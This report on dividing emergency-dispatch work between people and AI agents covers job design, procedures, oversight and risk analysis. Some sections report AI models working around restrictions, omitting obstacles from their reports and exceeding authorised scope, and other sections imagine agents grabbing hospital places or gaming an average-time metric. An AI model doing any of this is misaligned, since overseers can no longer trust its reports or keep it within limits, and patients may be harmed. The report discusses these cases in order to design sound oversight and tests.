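The service would therefore also need simulated shifts in which dispatchers use the agent. Most of the NASA measures would apply here too. Observers could count how often the agent interrupts a dispatcher, how much time the dispatcher spends checking it, and how often it does something the dispatcher didn't expect. On some shifts, the testers should make the agent rank a serious call too low, without telling the dispatchers when. If the dispatchers catch the mistake only when the queue is short, the test has shown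 the allocation to work only on quiet shifts.

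## What happens to people's jobs when an AI agent joins the team?

An allocation can stay within every limit in the diagram of work organisation possibilities and still leave a dispatcher with a bad job. A job includes the functions one person performs, along with the authority to make decisions about them, feedback on the results, some variety, and enough practice to keep the necessary skills.

Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, note that machines usually take over tasks, not whole jobs. The remaining tasks can then become harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, with or without help from a chatbot. The chatbot made the work more efficient overall by taking on routine tasks. But it also filtered out uninterested customers,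 which left the salespeople with the more difficult ones, and the less skilled salespeople took longer. An agent that handled the simple emergency calls could likewise leave new dispatchers with the harder calls and slow them down, even if their job description stayed the same.

### What makes a good job

Researchers in work design study how organisations combine tasks and responsibilities into jobs. Parker and Grote group the features that matter into five kinds:

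- autonomy and control, meaning how much say people have over decisions, methods and timing
- skill variety and use, meaning whether the work is varied and worthwhile and draws on what people can do
- feedback, meaning whether people find out how well they did and have chances to learn
- social contact and support
- demands, such as workload, time pressure and electronic monitoring

Autonomy can improve results as well as morale. In a 1990 factory study, Wall and colleagues compared machine operators who could deal with problems themselves to those who only monitored the machines and left problems to specialists. When operators had control, the system performed better and their well-being was higher, especially where the work was unpredictable.

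The same technology can also produce different jobs. Parker and Grote describe a study of robotic surgery in which senior surgeons did more of each operation and left trainees the routine parts. The trainees finished with the legal authority to perform robotic surgery but without the skill. In another study, a surgical robot at first left the scrub nurses with little to do except lay out instruments and clear up. Then a frustrated trainee surgeon asked a senior nurse to assist at the patient's side so that he could work at the console. The nurse became very good at it, and the nurses ended up with a larger role than they had before the robot. The hospital could have planned that role from the start.

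### KOMPASS and complementary allocation

A Swiss method called KOMPASS builds such criteria into the allocation itself. It belongs to the sociotechnical tradition, in which designers plan technology and the organisation of work together. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002), in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, trace that tradition to studies of British coal mines that had lost productivity after introducing new machinery. Miners had worked in small groups whose members could do one another's jobs and were paid for all the coal that three shifts hauled. The mines had replaced these with larger groups of specialists who were paid for their own tasks. When something went wrong, the specialists had neither the skills nor the motivation to fix it together.

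KOMPASS uses complementary allocation, in which designers look for a combination of people and machines that can achieve something neither could alone. Grote and colleagues contrast this with three other methods: giving each task to whichever is cheaper, giving each task to whichever does it better, and automating everything possible and leaving people the rest. They object mainly that designers who use these methods do not set out to create meaningful jobs.

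Designers using KOMPASS apply criteria at three levels. The questions below paraphrase some of them for the ambulance control room.

| Level | Examples of what designers ask |
|---|---|
| The whole work system | Can the control room deal with a disturbance where it arises? Can dispatchers do one another's work? |
| One person's work | Does the dispatcher plan and decide as well as carry out? Are there chances to learn? Is the work varied? |
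| Person and machine | Can the dispatcher follow what the agent is doing and influence it? Can the dispatcher choose when, where and how to act, and how closely to pay attention? |

Černetič and Blatnik (2005), in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, used an extended version of KOMPASS to evaluate a system for ordering parts at a Slovenian factory that makes electricity meters. They multiplied a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion by a weight from 0 to 2 for its importance. People's individual tasks were rated very good on average, and the greatest room for improvement was in dividing work between people and machines more flexibly. But the final scores came from an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software, and someone who ordered parts with it all day might have rated those tasks differently.

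### Redesigning a dispatcher's job

An invented example shows how a designer could use these criteria. An ambulance dispatcher handles 60 calls in an eight-hour shift and performs six functions. The service moves three of them to an AI agent: ranking calls, choosing ambulances and finding a hospital with room. The table gives the dispatcher's minutes per shift.

| Work | Original job | With the agent | After a redesign |
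|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning callers | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Ranking calls | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Choosing ambulances | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Guiding crews | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Finding a hospital with room | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Coaching trainees | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Setting the agent's goals and limits | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Checking the agent's decisions | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Handling exceptions | 0 | 48 | 32 |
| Answering for the agent's results | 0 | 20 | 10 |
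| Total | 420 | 408 | 367 |

The agent does 180 minutes of the dispatcher's work but saves only 12 minutes, because working with it takes the dispatcher 168 minutes. The agent makes three decisions for each of 60 calls, and the dispatcher spends 90 minutes checking them, at 30 seconds per decision. The 12 calls that the agent cannot handle take the dispatcher another 48 minutes, at four minutes each. The dispatcher spends the remaining 30 minutes telling the agent what to prioritize and explaining its decisions to crews and managers.

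The new job is worse than the old one on most of Parker and Grote's criteria. The dispatcher has the authority to reject the agent's decisions but little time to assess them, and rarely ranks calls unless the agent has failed. Nobody tells the dispatcher how the agent's decisions turned out. The dispatcher no longer talks with hospital staff, and 180 requests for approval interrupt the remaining work.

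Suppose the service redesigns the job. The dispatcher still questions every caller and marks about 20 of the 60 calls as serious. For each of these, the dispatcher ranks the call and chooses the ambulance before seeing the agent's choice. The agent then points out anything that counts against the decision. The agent handles the other 40 calls without prior approval, within limits the dispatcher sets at the start of the shift. Later, the dispatcher reviews ten of those 40 against what the crews found on arrival, spending three minutes on each.

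| Criterion | With the agent | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | Approves or rejects one decision at a time | Decides the serious calls and sets limits for the rest |
| Skill variety and use | Ranks calls only when the agent cannot | Ranks about 20 calls every shift |
| Feedback | Seldom learns what happened | Sees the outcome of ten of the agent's calls |
| Social contact | Has lost contact with hospitals | Has still lost it |
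| Demands | 180 approvals | No routine approvals, but a higher share of serious decisions |

Under the redesign, nobody checks the 40 minor calls before an ambulance leaves, so if the dispatcher wrongly marks a call as minor, the agent is the only safeguard. The managers who approve this arrangement, rather than the dispatcher, should therefore answer for decisions that the dispatcher was not asked to check. Trainees would also have fewer ordinary calls to practise on, so the dispatcher could use the coaching time to have them rank some of the 40 before they see the agent's answer.

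### Methods for giving people an active role

In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) propose a method that follows a similar order. Designers study how people do the task now, then design the human role, and only then the interface. They argue that a good interface cannot make up for a role that nobody could perform.

For each part of the task, designers list ways AI could support or replace the person and describe what the person would then do. They rate each resulting role as low, medium or high on knowledge (whether the person regularly uses the expertise the work requires) and learning (whether the person gains experience, reflects on it and can test new ideas in practice). If the ratings are poor, they change the AI's functions and try again.

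In one fictional example, a heating and ventilation company spends too long preparing quotations. If AI analysed the data from earlier projects and produced the requirements for a new system, the engineers would lose the knowledge they need to judge those requirements and plan the system. In the final division of work, the engineers therefore analyse the data without AI. When they plan a system, they propose options and the AI lists evidence for and against each.

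This protects the engineers' expertise but gives up much of what the company wanted, since its original complaint was that it had too many old quotations to learn from. A compromise might be for the AI to find relevant past projects and for the engineers to interpret them. Starting from how people work now also risks building present habits into the new design, which cognitive work analysis tries to avoid. Designers could use cognitive work analysis to set out the possible roles, then use the criteria for knowledge and learning to help choose among them.

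Dettling and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that method, start from the agent instead. They propose replacing one large agent that nobody understands with many small ones, called primitives, which people direct by choosing strategies and setting priorities. A good primitive has a clear purpose, works in a way people can follow, and is small enough to understand but large enough that people don't have too many to manage. To find candidates, designers break a task into a hierarchy and work up from the bottom until a piece meets all three criteria.

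In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Identify the trains that a blocked section will affect in the next hour" is a better one because the controller can state what information and rule the task requires. The controller still does the harder work of choosing a strategy. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. The greatest uncertainty is whether a controller could direct dozens of primitives during a major disruption, when an agent that handled the whole problem might be faster.

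### How much involvement do workers want?

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The workers rated computer-based tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. One question was how much workers would like AI to do the task completely. Another used the five-point Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI agent handles the task alone, at H3 the human and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

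Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, they favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with the AI agent. They chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%.

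These figures give designers a reason to consult workers, but they aren't enough to judge any particular job. The scale question was about how much collaboration the task would need, so some answers may reflect doubts about AI rather than a wish to stay involved. The survey also covered existing tasks one at a time. A dispatcher might happily hand over ranking, choosing ambulances and finding hospitals when asked about each, but still dislike the job of checking all three. AI has also improved greatly since early 2025, so the experts' ratings are out of date.

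### Do people keep their skills?

The dispatcher's job was redesigned on the assumption that people lose skills they don't use. Evidence that this happens with AI is growing but uneven. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the study had 52 engineers, and those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without.

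Developers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers did not assign people to these ways of working, so the difference may come from more curious developers asking more questions. The experiment measured learning over a short time and cannot show how years of working with an agent affect an expert.

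*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Critics replied that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures did not fall significantly. The study suggests that using AI may have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, but doesn't establish this.

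Employers may have little immediate reason to act on such warnings. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep a worker involved in a task that AI does better. This reduces output now but builds the skill the firm will need if the AI fails. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar conflict by recommending that pilots regularly fly by hand and train in simulators. An ambulance service could likewise reserve some calls for dispatchers, though callers might reasonably object if the agent would have handled their emergencies better.

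### From writing code to reviewing it

Software engineering shows how far a job can move towards oversight. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. An engineer's job is then likely to involve more directing and reviewing of code than writing it. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measures the amount of code rather than its usefulness, so it doesn't necessarily show the 45-fold increase in productivity that TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports.

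Checking becomes a problem when a team produces much more code. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code's team has responded. The team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which suggests that software did much of the reviewing.

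Some developers welcome the change. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 12.4% described new kinds of work centred on directing AI agents and building for them. The survey was about what AI newly lets developers do, so it was more likely to bring out gains than losses. Choudhuri also concluded that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to supply the judgement.

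### Can oversight be a good job?

Zinsli and colleagues argue that supervising AI is beyond human ability, because the AI processes more data than a person can and uses a model the person does not understand. Improving the AI makes this worse, since a more capable system's mistakes are harder to recognise. They conclude that people should neither supervise AI nor bear responsibility for its recommendations.

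People can sometimes oversee work they could not do themselves, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A dispatcher could not compare every way of assigning forty ambulances but can see that one is driving away from its patient. It is harder to judge whether the agent has ranked a quiet caller too low, because the mistake may become visible only when the patient gets worse. Whether a person can oversee the agent therefore depends on the function, and a designer can find out which functions allow it before creating the job.

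Parker and Grote favour holding people accountable only for processes they can understand, predict and influence. They report that researchers disagree about what to do when that becomes impossible. Some would fully automate such systems and hold the designers and the organisations that run them accountable. In an experiment by Itoh and Inagaki, a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two that gave them ultimate control. Parker still argues for human control. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, she says that explaining how algorithms work is not enough and that organisations must design systems that actively support oversight.

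Even a well-supported overseer has limited time. Suppose each agent in the control room makes 20 decisions an hour. If the dispatcher checks every decision for 30 seconds, each agent takes ten minutes an hour, so one dispatcher can oversee six agents. If the dispatcher handles only exceptions, and each agent refers one decision in ten at four minutes each, each agent takes eight minutes an hour and the dispatcher can oversee seven.

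If better agents passed on only one decision in a hundred, the same dispatcher could in theory oversee 75 of them. The agents would make 1,500 decisions an hour, and the dispatcher would see 15, all of them difficult, with no ordinary calls for comparison. The dispatcher would then get hardly any of the practice needed to do the job well. A service that wanted good judgements on those 15 would have to give each dispatcher far fewer than 75 agents and let the dispatcher spend the spare time on ordinary calls.

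## How should procedures be written when an AI agent carries out part of them?

Once an ambulance service has decided what its dispatchers and its AI agent will each do, it has to tell them how to work together, usually through written procedures. Procedures written only for people can leave a lot out because dispatchers already know, for example, that they shouldn't exaggerate a patient's symptoms to get a hospital bed. It is less safe to assume that an agent knows this.

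### Where procedures come in the design

The nuclear industry is unusually explicit about where procedures come from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how well a plant's designers have provided for the people who will run it, using criteria in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), known as NUREG-0711. The review has twelve elements, several of which build on one another in sequence.

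1. Designers start from the plant's goals, which are to keep the public safe and to generate power, and identify the functions that achieve them.
2. They allocate each function to people, to automation or to a combination of the two.
3. They break people's functions down into tasks and identify the alarms, information and controls that each task requires.
4. They group the tasks into jobs and check that the workload of each job is acceptable.
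5. They use the results to develop displays, procedures and training.

Procedure writers start from an allocation of functions that has already been made. If nobody can take a function back from the automation in time, better wording won't fix the problem. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects designers to keep the allocation up to date throughout the plant's life, so a writer who finds such a problem has grounds for reopening the allocation.

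The NRC also asks designers to state the purpose of every high-level function and the signs that it is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and ready to end. The signs that a function is ready to end are easy to forget when writing for people, who tend to notice when a task has become pointless. An agent might not notice, and might keep looking for a hospital after the crew has driven to one.

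The NRC wants emergency procedures to be based on symptoms. Operators respond to what the instruments show, such as a falling water level, without first having to work out which accident has happened. Such a procedure can help in an accident that nobody foresaw, as long as the symptoms are familiar. This makes it partly event-independent, which is what cognitive work analysis aims for.

The 2012 criteria are still current. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) refer to them as the NRC's detailed procedures for reviewing designs. In 2026 the commission also finalised Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors that explicitly requires human factors engineering, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. But the criteria for procedures are written for human readers, since applicants have to show that their procedures are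 easy to understand and that plant personnel can carry them out.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* describes computer systems that already gather and evaluate the information for a procedure but still need people to oversee them. An agent that also carries out the steps needs more instructions, because its mistakes can have consequences before anyone reads its output.

### Steps and limits

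Hierarchical task analysis, the most popular way to analyse tasks, breaks a goal into steps and adds a plan that gives their order. Here is an invented analysis of finding a hospital for a patient in an ambulance.

1. Read the crew's report on the patient.
2. Find the nearest hospital with the right department and a free place.
3. Ask that hospital to take the patient.
4. Tell the crew where to go.

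The plan is to do the steps in order. If one hospital refuses, the plan is to go back to step 2 and try the next nearest hospital. This is almost a procedure already, which helps explain the method's appeal.

Instead of such a list, a cognitive work analysis of the same work would show that the hospital must be able to treat the patient, that the patient must arrive in time, that hospitals decide whom they admit, and that other patients need the same places.

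Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, compared the two methods using analyses of a software tool for planning military helicopter missions. The methods rest on very different theories and had produced entirely different analyses, but the researchers found the results highly complementary and recommended applying both methods to the same system. This suggests that someone who uses only one will miss things, though a comparison of analyses doesn't establish that designers who use both end up with better software.

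A procedure writer can use hierarchical task analysis to find an order of steps that works on most days, and cognitive work analysis to help see which parts of that order matter. For example, someone has to read the crew's report before choosing a hospital, because the choice depends on what is wrong with the patient. But people ask hospitals about free places one at a time only because they use a telephone.

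Hierarchical task analysis can include an AI agent. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the human factors consultancy Human Reliability, describes a task that goes from three steps to seven when an AI system is added. In the original three steps, an operator checks a reading, the operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change.

1. The AI system monitors the reading continuously.
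2. It alerts the operator to a deviation.
3. The operator reviews its recommendation.
4. The operator confirms or overrides the action.
5. The AI system makes the adjustment.
6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the AI system's log and approves.

The operator had two steps before and now has three, although the AI system has taken over both of the original ones. Writing out the steps shows this teamwork and lets a designer try reassigning a step. But the list covers only the case in which the AI system detects the deviation and makes a sensible recommendation.

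### Following the steps or pursuing the goal

Suppose a hospital loses power, but the booking system that the ambulance service consults still shows the six places that were free that morning, and the hospital still accepts new patients automatically. An agent that followed the four steps exactly would keep sending ambulances there. A human dispatcher might hear about the power cut from a crew and stop, even though no step required it.

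Written rules can also fit fairly common situations poorly. According to Human Reliability, researchers studying how AI might work in intensive care found that nurses sometimes gave a drug without a prescription, which hospital rules forbade. The nurses did this when the drug was urgent and no doctor was available, and they saw less risk if, for example, the patient was already receiving that drug. An AI system built around the written rule might have blocked them, leaving them to delay the treatment or find a way around the system.

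The researchers considered letting the nurse record the drug and having the system immediately alert a doctor to review it. The nurses said this could never go into the design, because managers who learned of the practice would try to stop it. An analyst who relied only on the rulebook or only on the managers would therefore have missed the practice. Fire crews also depart from their rules, but their department openly accepted it.

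Giving the agent a goal instead, and letting it choose the steps, can go wrong in a different way. An agent told to find a suitable hospital as quickly as possible might reserve a place at three hospitals, take the first to confirm and cancel the others. Its patient would get a place sooner, but the two unused places would be unavailable to other patients for several minutes.

Probably nobody would have written a rule against this, because a dispatcher would have to make three telephone calls and then two more to cancel, and that effort kept the practice rare. The agent can do it all in seconds. Analysts may be able to catch such problems in strategies analysis by asking whether each method that people avoid because it is laborious would still be acceptable if it took no effort.

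I would therefore give the agent both, a usual order of steps and a set of limits, with the limits taking priority.

The agent may change the order of the steps when the situation calls for it, but it may not cross a limit. If it can't reach the goal within the limits, it has to stop and tell someone.

### A procedure for finding a hospital

The table sets out an invented procedure of this kind, with the part of the analysis that supplies each line.

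| Line | Wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the patient to a hospital that can treat them in time. | Work domain analysis (purposes and values) |
| Start | Begin when a crew reports that its patient needs a hospital. | Control task analysis |
| Limits | The hospital must have the right department and must agree to take the patient. Describe the patient only as the crew did. Hold a place at one hospital at a time. | Work domain analysis, with strategies analysis for the last limit |
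| Usual order | Read the report, find the nearest suitable hospital, request a place, tell the crew. | Hierarchical task analysis |
| Who may act | The agent may request places for patients the crew has not marked as critical. The dispatcher handles critical patients and may take over any case. Only the shift supervisor may allow an exception to a limit. | Social organisation and cooperation analysis |
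| Stop | Stop when the crew has a destination, when a dispatcher says so, when five minutes have passed without a hospital agreeing, when two sources of information conflict, or when every remaining option would break a limit. | Control task analysis, with competencies analysis for the time limit and for conflicts the agent cannot resolve |
| Report | Give the patient's condition, the hospitals tried and their answers, any place still held, anything that blocked the work, and anything not checked. | Control task analysis (the decision ladder) |
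| Hand back | Send the case to the dispatcher in charge and sound an alert. Keep any place already held but request no others. If nobody accepts the case within a minute, alert the supervisor. | Social organisation and cooperation analysis |

Most of these lines match items in the NRC's list of what a procedure should contain, which includes its purpose, prerequisites, precautions, limitations and acceptance criteria. The list doesn't include how to divide steps between people and machines or how to hand work back. The NRC covers those matters elsewhere: it asks designers to allow for people's duty to monitor automation and take over from it, and it requires training in how to switch to backup systems. With an agent, it seems safer to put them in the procedure as well, so that both parties can refer to them.

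The five-minute limit is calculated back from the time the crew is ready to leave. Suppose that is usually ten minutes after the crew asks for a hospital. A dispatcher needs one minute to accept the case and read the agent's report, then four minutes to find a hospital by telephone. The agent must therefore stop after 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 minutes. This leaves no spare time, so a cautious service would choose a shorter limit.

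The calculation also assumes that cases come back one at a time. If the booking system fails just after three crews have asked for hospitals, all three cases will come back together. A single dispatcher who receives them at the five-minute mark will finish them at 10, 15 and 20 minutes, so two crews will have to wait. If the agent hands them back immediately, the last will still take until the fifteenth minute. With a second dispatcher as well, every crew will have a destination within ten minutes. The service should therefore add an instruction for the agent to hand back every case immediately when the booking system fails, and for the supervisor to bring in a second dispatcher.

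The agent's report matters because the dispatcher joins the work partway through. On a decision ladder, the agent has carried out some of the data-processing steps, and the dispatcher needs the resulting knowledge. If the agent reports only that it found no hospital, the dispatcher has to start again from the crew's description and may call hospitals the agent has already tried. The handback transfers only the work, because the dispatcher remains responsible for the queue throughout.

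### Do agents stop, and do they report?

A written limit is useful only if the agent keeps to it, and a service can't assume that it will just because the limit is in the instructions or a tool enforces part of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. These examples don't show how often such actions occur.

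Newer models seem to be improving in this respect. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Half the old rate may still be too high for an ambulance service. If an older agent broke a limit once in every thousand hospital requests, halving that rate would reduce the breaches from 20 to 10 a year at a service making 20,000 requests annually.

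An agent can get better at respecting limits and still become worse at telling people what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

In the control room, an agent that couldn't open the crew's report might choose a hospital based on the original emergency call. The hospital might have the department that the caller's description suggested and agree to take the patient. Even if the crew had since found a different injury, the dispatcher would see a normal booking and have no reason to check it.

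OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the wording of instructions can change what an agent reports, at least in software work. The ambulance service could add a separate field for "anything that blocked the work" and require the agent to fill it in every time, even when the answer is "nothing". A blank field would then be a warning. Someone would still have to compare a sample of reports with the agent's logs to catch any false "nothing".

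Microsoft has proposed a general requirement that a model fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The requirement is part of a 37-page draft code intended to guide the company's model development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows what the company intends and is not evidence of how any model behaves.

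The rule matches the "stop" line in the hospital procedure, and the example of the intensive care nurses shows the harm it could do. An agent that followed the rule and refused to release a drug without a prescription could leave a patient without urgent treatment. If the agent simply stops, the patient waits until somebody notices, but if it immediately alerts a person who can allow an exception, the delay might be only a few seconds. Organisations that want agents to fail safely therefore need to decide beforehand who can grant exceptions and make sure that one of those people is always on duty.

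Where possible, the service should also build the limits into its equipment. If the booking system accepts only one reservation per patient, the agent can't hold three places however it interprets its instructions. Anthropic's cases suggest this won't always be enough, since some involved getting around technical restrictions. Somebody should therefore review refused requests as well as successful ones. If an agent repeatedly tries to make a second reservation, there is a problem even if the system blocks every attempt.

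### Trying the procedure out

The NRC expects applicants to check that procedures are correct and that people can carry them out, if possible by walking through them on a full simulator or in the plant itself. Otherwise, applicants can talk through the procedures at a table. They then test how the procedures are used in a simulation of the whole system.

Talking through the hospital procedure would work for checking the dispatcher's part, but testers have to run the agent to find out what it does. They could have every suitable hospital refuse the patient and see whether the agent stops after five minutes. They could leave a colleague's login for the booking system where the agent can access it and see whether the agent uses it to reserve a second place. They could also make the crew's report unreadable and see whether the agent mentions this.

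The service should test the handback with real dispatchers, giving them the agent's report while they are busy with other work. If they take six minutes to find a hospital instead of the assumed four, the agent has to stop after three minutes. The service should repeat the test periodically, because dispatchers who rarely call hospitals will probably get slower at it.

The NRC also wants applicants to make sure that a change to one procedure doesn't conflict with the others. The ambulance service might already have a plan for major accidents under which dispatchers reserve places at several hospitals before they know how many people are hurt. The agent, limited to one place per patient, would then be unable to help, or might cancel reservations that a dispatcher had made on purpose. The writer could add an exception for major accidents, but would also have to specify who declares a major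 accident and how the agent finds out.

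## Can work be allocated to an AI agent whose capabilities are not yet specified?

The ambulance service could write a hospital procedure for its agent because testers could run the agent and watch what it did. Often nobody can test an agent in time. A service may have to decide on its staffing, screens and training two years before its agent arrives, or buy an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

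Three different situations are easy to confuse here.

- **Unbuilt but specified.** A supplier has promised software that locates every ambulance to within ten metres but hasn't finished writing it.
- **Unknown.** The service can have a general-purpose agent tomorrow, but nobody knows how well it ranks emergencies.
- **Changing.** The service has tested the agent and put it to work, and then its abilities change.

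### An aircraft that existed only as a concept

It is difficult to plan work with a system that nobody can yet observe. Researchers call this the envisioned-world problem. Australia faced this problem when it decided to buy an Airborne Early Warning and Control aircraft, whose crew would track other aircraft and direct fighters. No manufacturer had yet built the aircraft, which would be the first of its kind.

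Naikar explains why the standard methods of designing a team were unsuitable. Some start by observing the work, but nobody was yet doing it on this aircraft or any equivalent. Others start from a full set of task sequences, which nobody could write because engineers had not settled enough of the technical details. Such sequences would also leave out the new practices that crews often invent as they get used to a system, and any events that nobody foresaw. An analysis of constraints does not depend on particular events or devices, so it could begin while the aircraft was still a concept.

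Naikar, Pearce and colleagues therefore based the crew's design on the initial phases of cognitive work analysis (*Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex Systems*, 2003). Naikar's later version of the technique has four steps.

1. Analysts choose the criteria that govern who does what, such as competencies or workload.
2. They apply these criteria, singly or together, to a model of the work. For example, they might give part of a decision ladder to one actor and the rest to another, then draw the boundary somewhere else.
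3. They establish what each division would require, such as the size of the team, its levels of hierarchy and its roles.
4. They design one team that can support the whole range of divisions.

One version of the resulting crew had seven positions, and six of the seven people could change what they did.

| Position | Work |
|---|---|
| Mission commander | Commanding the mission |
| Deputy mission commander | Deputising, controlling fighters or general surveillance |
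| Electronic support | Electronic support or general surveillance |
| Sensor manager | Managing the sensors or general surveillance |
| Three further positions | Controlling fighters or general surveillance |

The deputy relieved the commander of administrative duties when there were many of them. At other times, the deputy could do other work or act as a spare, so the rest of the crew could take longer breaks.

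Experts in the work judged the design suitable and better than the other team designs they had considered, and the Royal Australian Air Force adopted it. The analysis also led to changes in the aircraft's technical specifications so that it would better support this crew. These changes cost the government nothing because it had not yet signed a contract with the manufacturer. Van den Heever and Oosthuizen (2021), in *Application of Cognitive Work Analysis in early Phases of a Complex System*, cite research suggesting that early decisions about fitting people and systems together may account for as much as 60% of a system's lifetime cost, most of which cannot be reversed later.

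Naikar states explicitly that there was no empirical evidence that the method produced an effective team, or a better one than another technique would have. At the time there was no aircraft, mock-up or simulation in which to test the team. Even if the crew succeeded in a finished aircraft, there would be some doubt about the method, because good displays might have made any team succeed.

This is encouraging for a designer whose machine is not yet built, but the aircraft was an easier case than an unspecified AI agent. The air force had never seen the aircraft, but it had trained many operators and knew roughly what a person could learn to do. The analysts could also influence what the manufacturer built. Bisantz, Roth and colleagues (2003), in *Integrating cognitive analyses in a large scale system design*, had a similar opportunity with a ship's combat command centre, also the first of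 its kind. Their abstraction hierarchies and decision ladders informed recommendations on the level of automation and on people's roles. In such projects, analysts can work out the machine's share of the work first, and engineers can then build a machine to match. An ambulance service that subscribes to a general-purpose agent can choose its tools and instructions, but the supplier decides what the model can do.

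### An aircraft flown by artificial general intelligence

In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) analysed an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft whose abilities nobody could specify. It was run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities comparable to a person's. No such system existed at the time, so they looked for risks by imagining that parts of it had failed.

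They used two methods. The broken-nodes method starts from an abstraction hierarchy, in which each item is a node. Analysts suppose that one node fails and work out the consequences. The broken-links method starts from Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, which represents a system as networks of tasks, actors and information. Analysts suppose that something fails to pass between two points in a network.

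Both methods would work in the ambulance control room. Suppose the node for ranking emergencies fails. An analyst can follow the links upwards to patients who wait too long, and from there to the service's purpose of saving lives. Suppose instead that the ranking works but the link from the crews to the agent breaks. The agent never receives a crew's report that a patient has got worse, and it sends the only free ambulance to someone else. An analyst can work through both cases without knowing how the agent ranks calls.

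Salmon and his co-authors sorted the risks for the combat aircraft into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement

They concluded that existing defence design processes could manage most of the risks of sub-optimal performance, but that the others needed new controls. Conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence. The team's earlier study of the same aircraft, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), found that the most critical risks came when the AGI pursued goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it. *Summoning the demon* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion after applying three methods, but much the same researchers were analysing the same imaginary aircraft, so this is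 not independent confirmation.

The finding about goals is a serious problem for allocating work by ability. Suppose the ambulance service tells its agent to minimise the average time to reach a patient. Nine of ten calls come from town, where ambulances take 8 minutes, and one comes from a remote farm, where they take 40. The average is 11.2 minutes. A cleverer agent finds that keeping more ambulances in town cuts the town's time to 6 minutes and raises the farm's to 50, which brings the average down to 10.4. A test that measured only the average would support giving this agent more of the work, even though the farmer now waits 10 minutes longer.

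The findings of these studies also depend on the capabilities the analysts assumed the machine would have. Analysts can find a super-intelligence risk only if they assume that the machine might become super-intelligent. An analyst who assumed a very good autopilot that could not find its own way to a goal would have found mostly performance risks in the same diagrams. The methods help analysts work through the consequences of an assumption systematically, but the analysts have to supply the assumption themselves.

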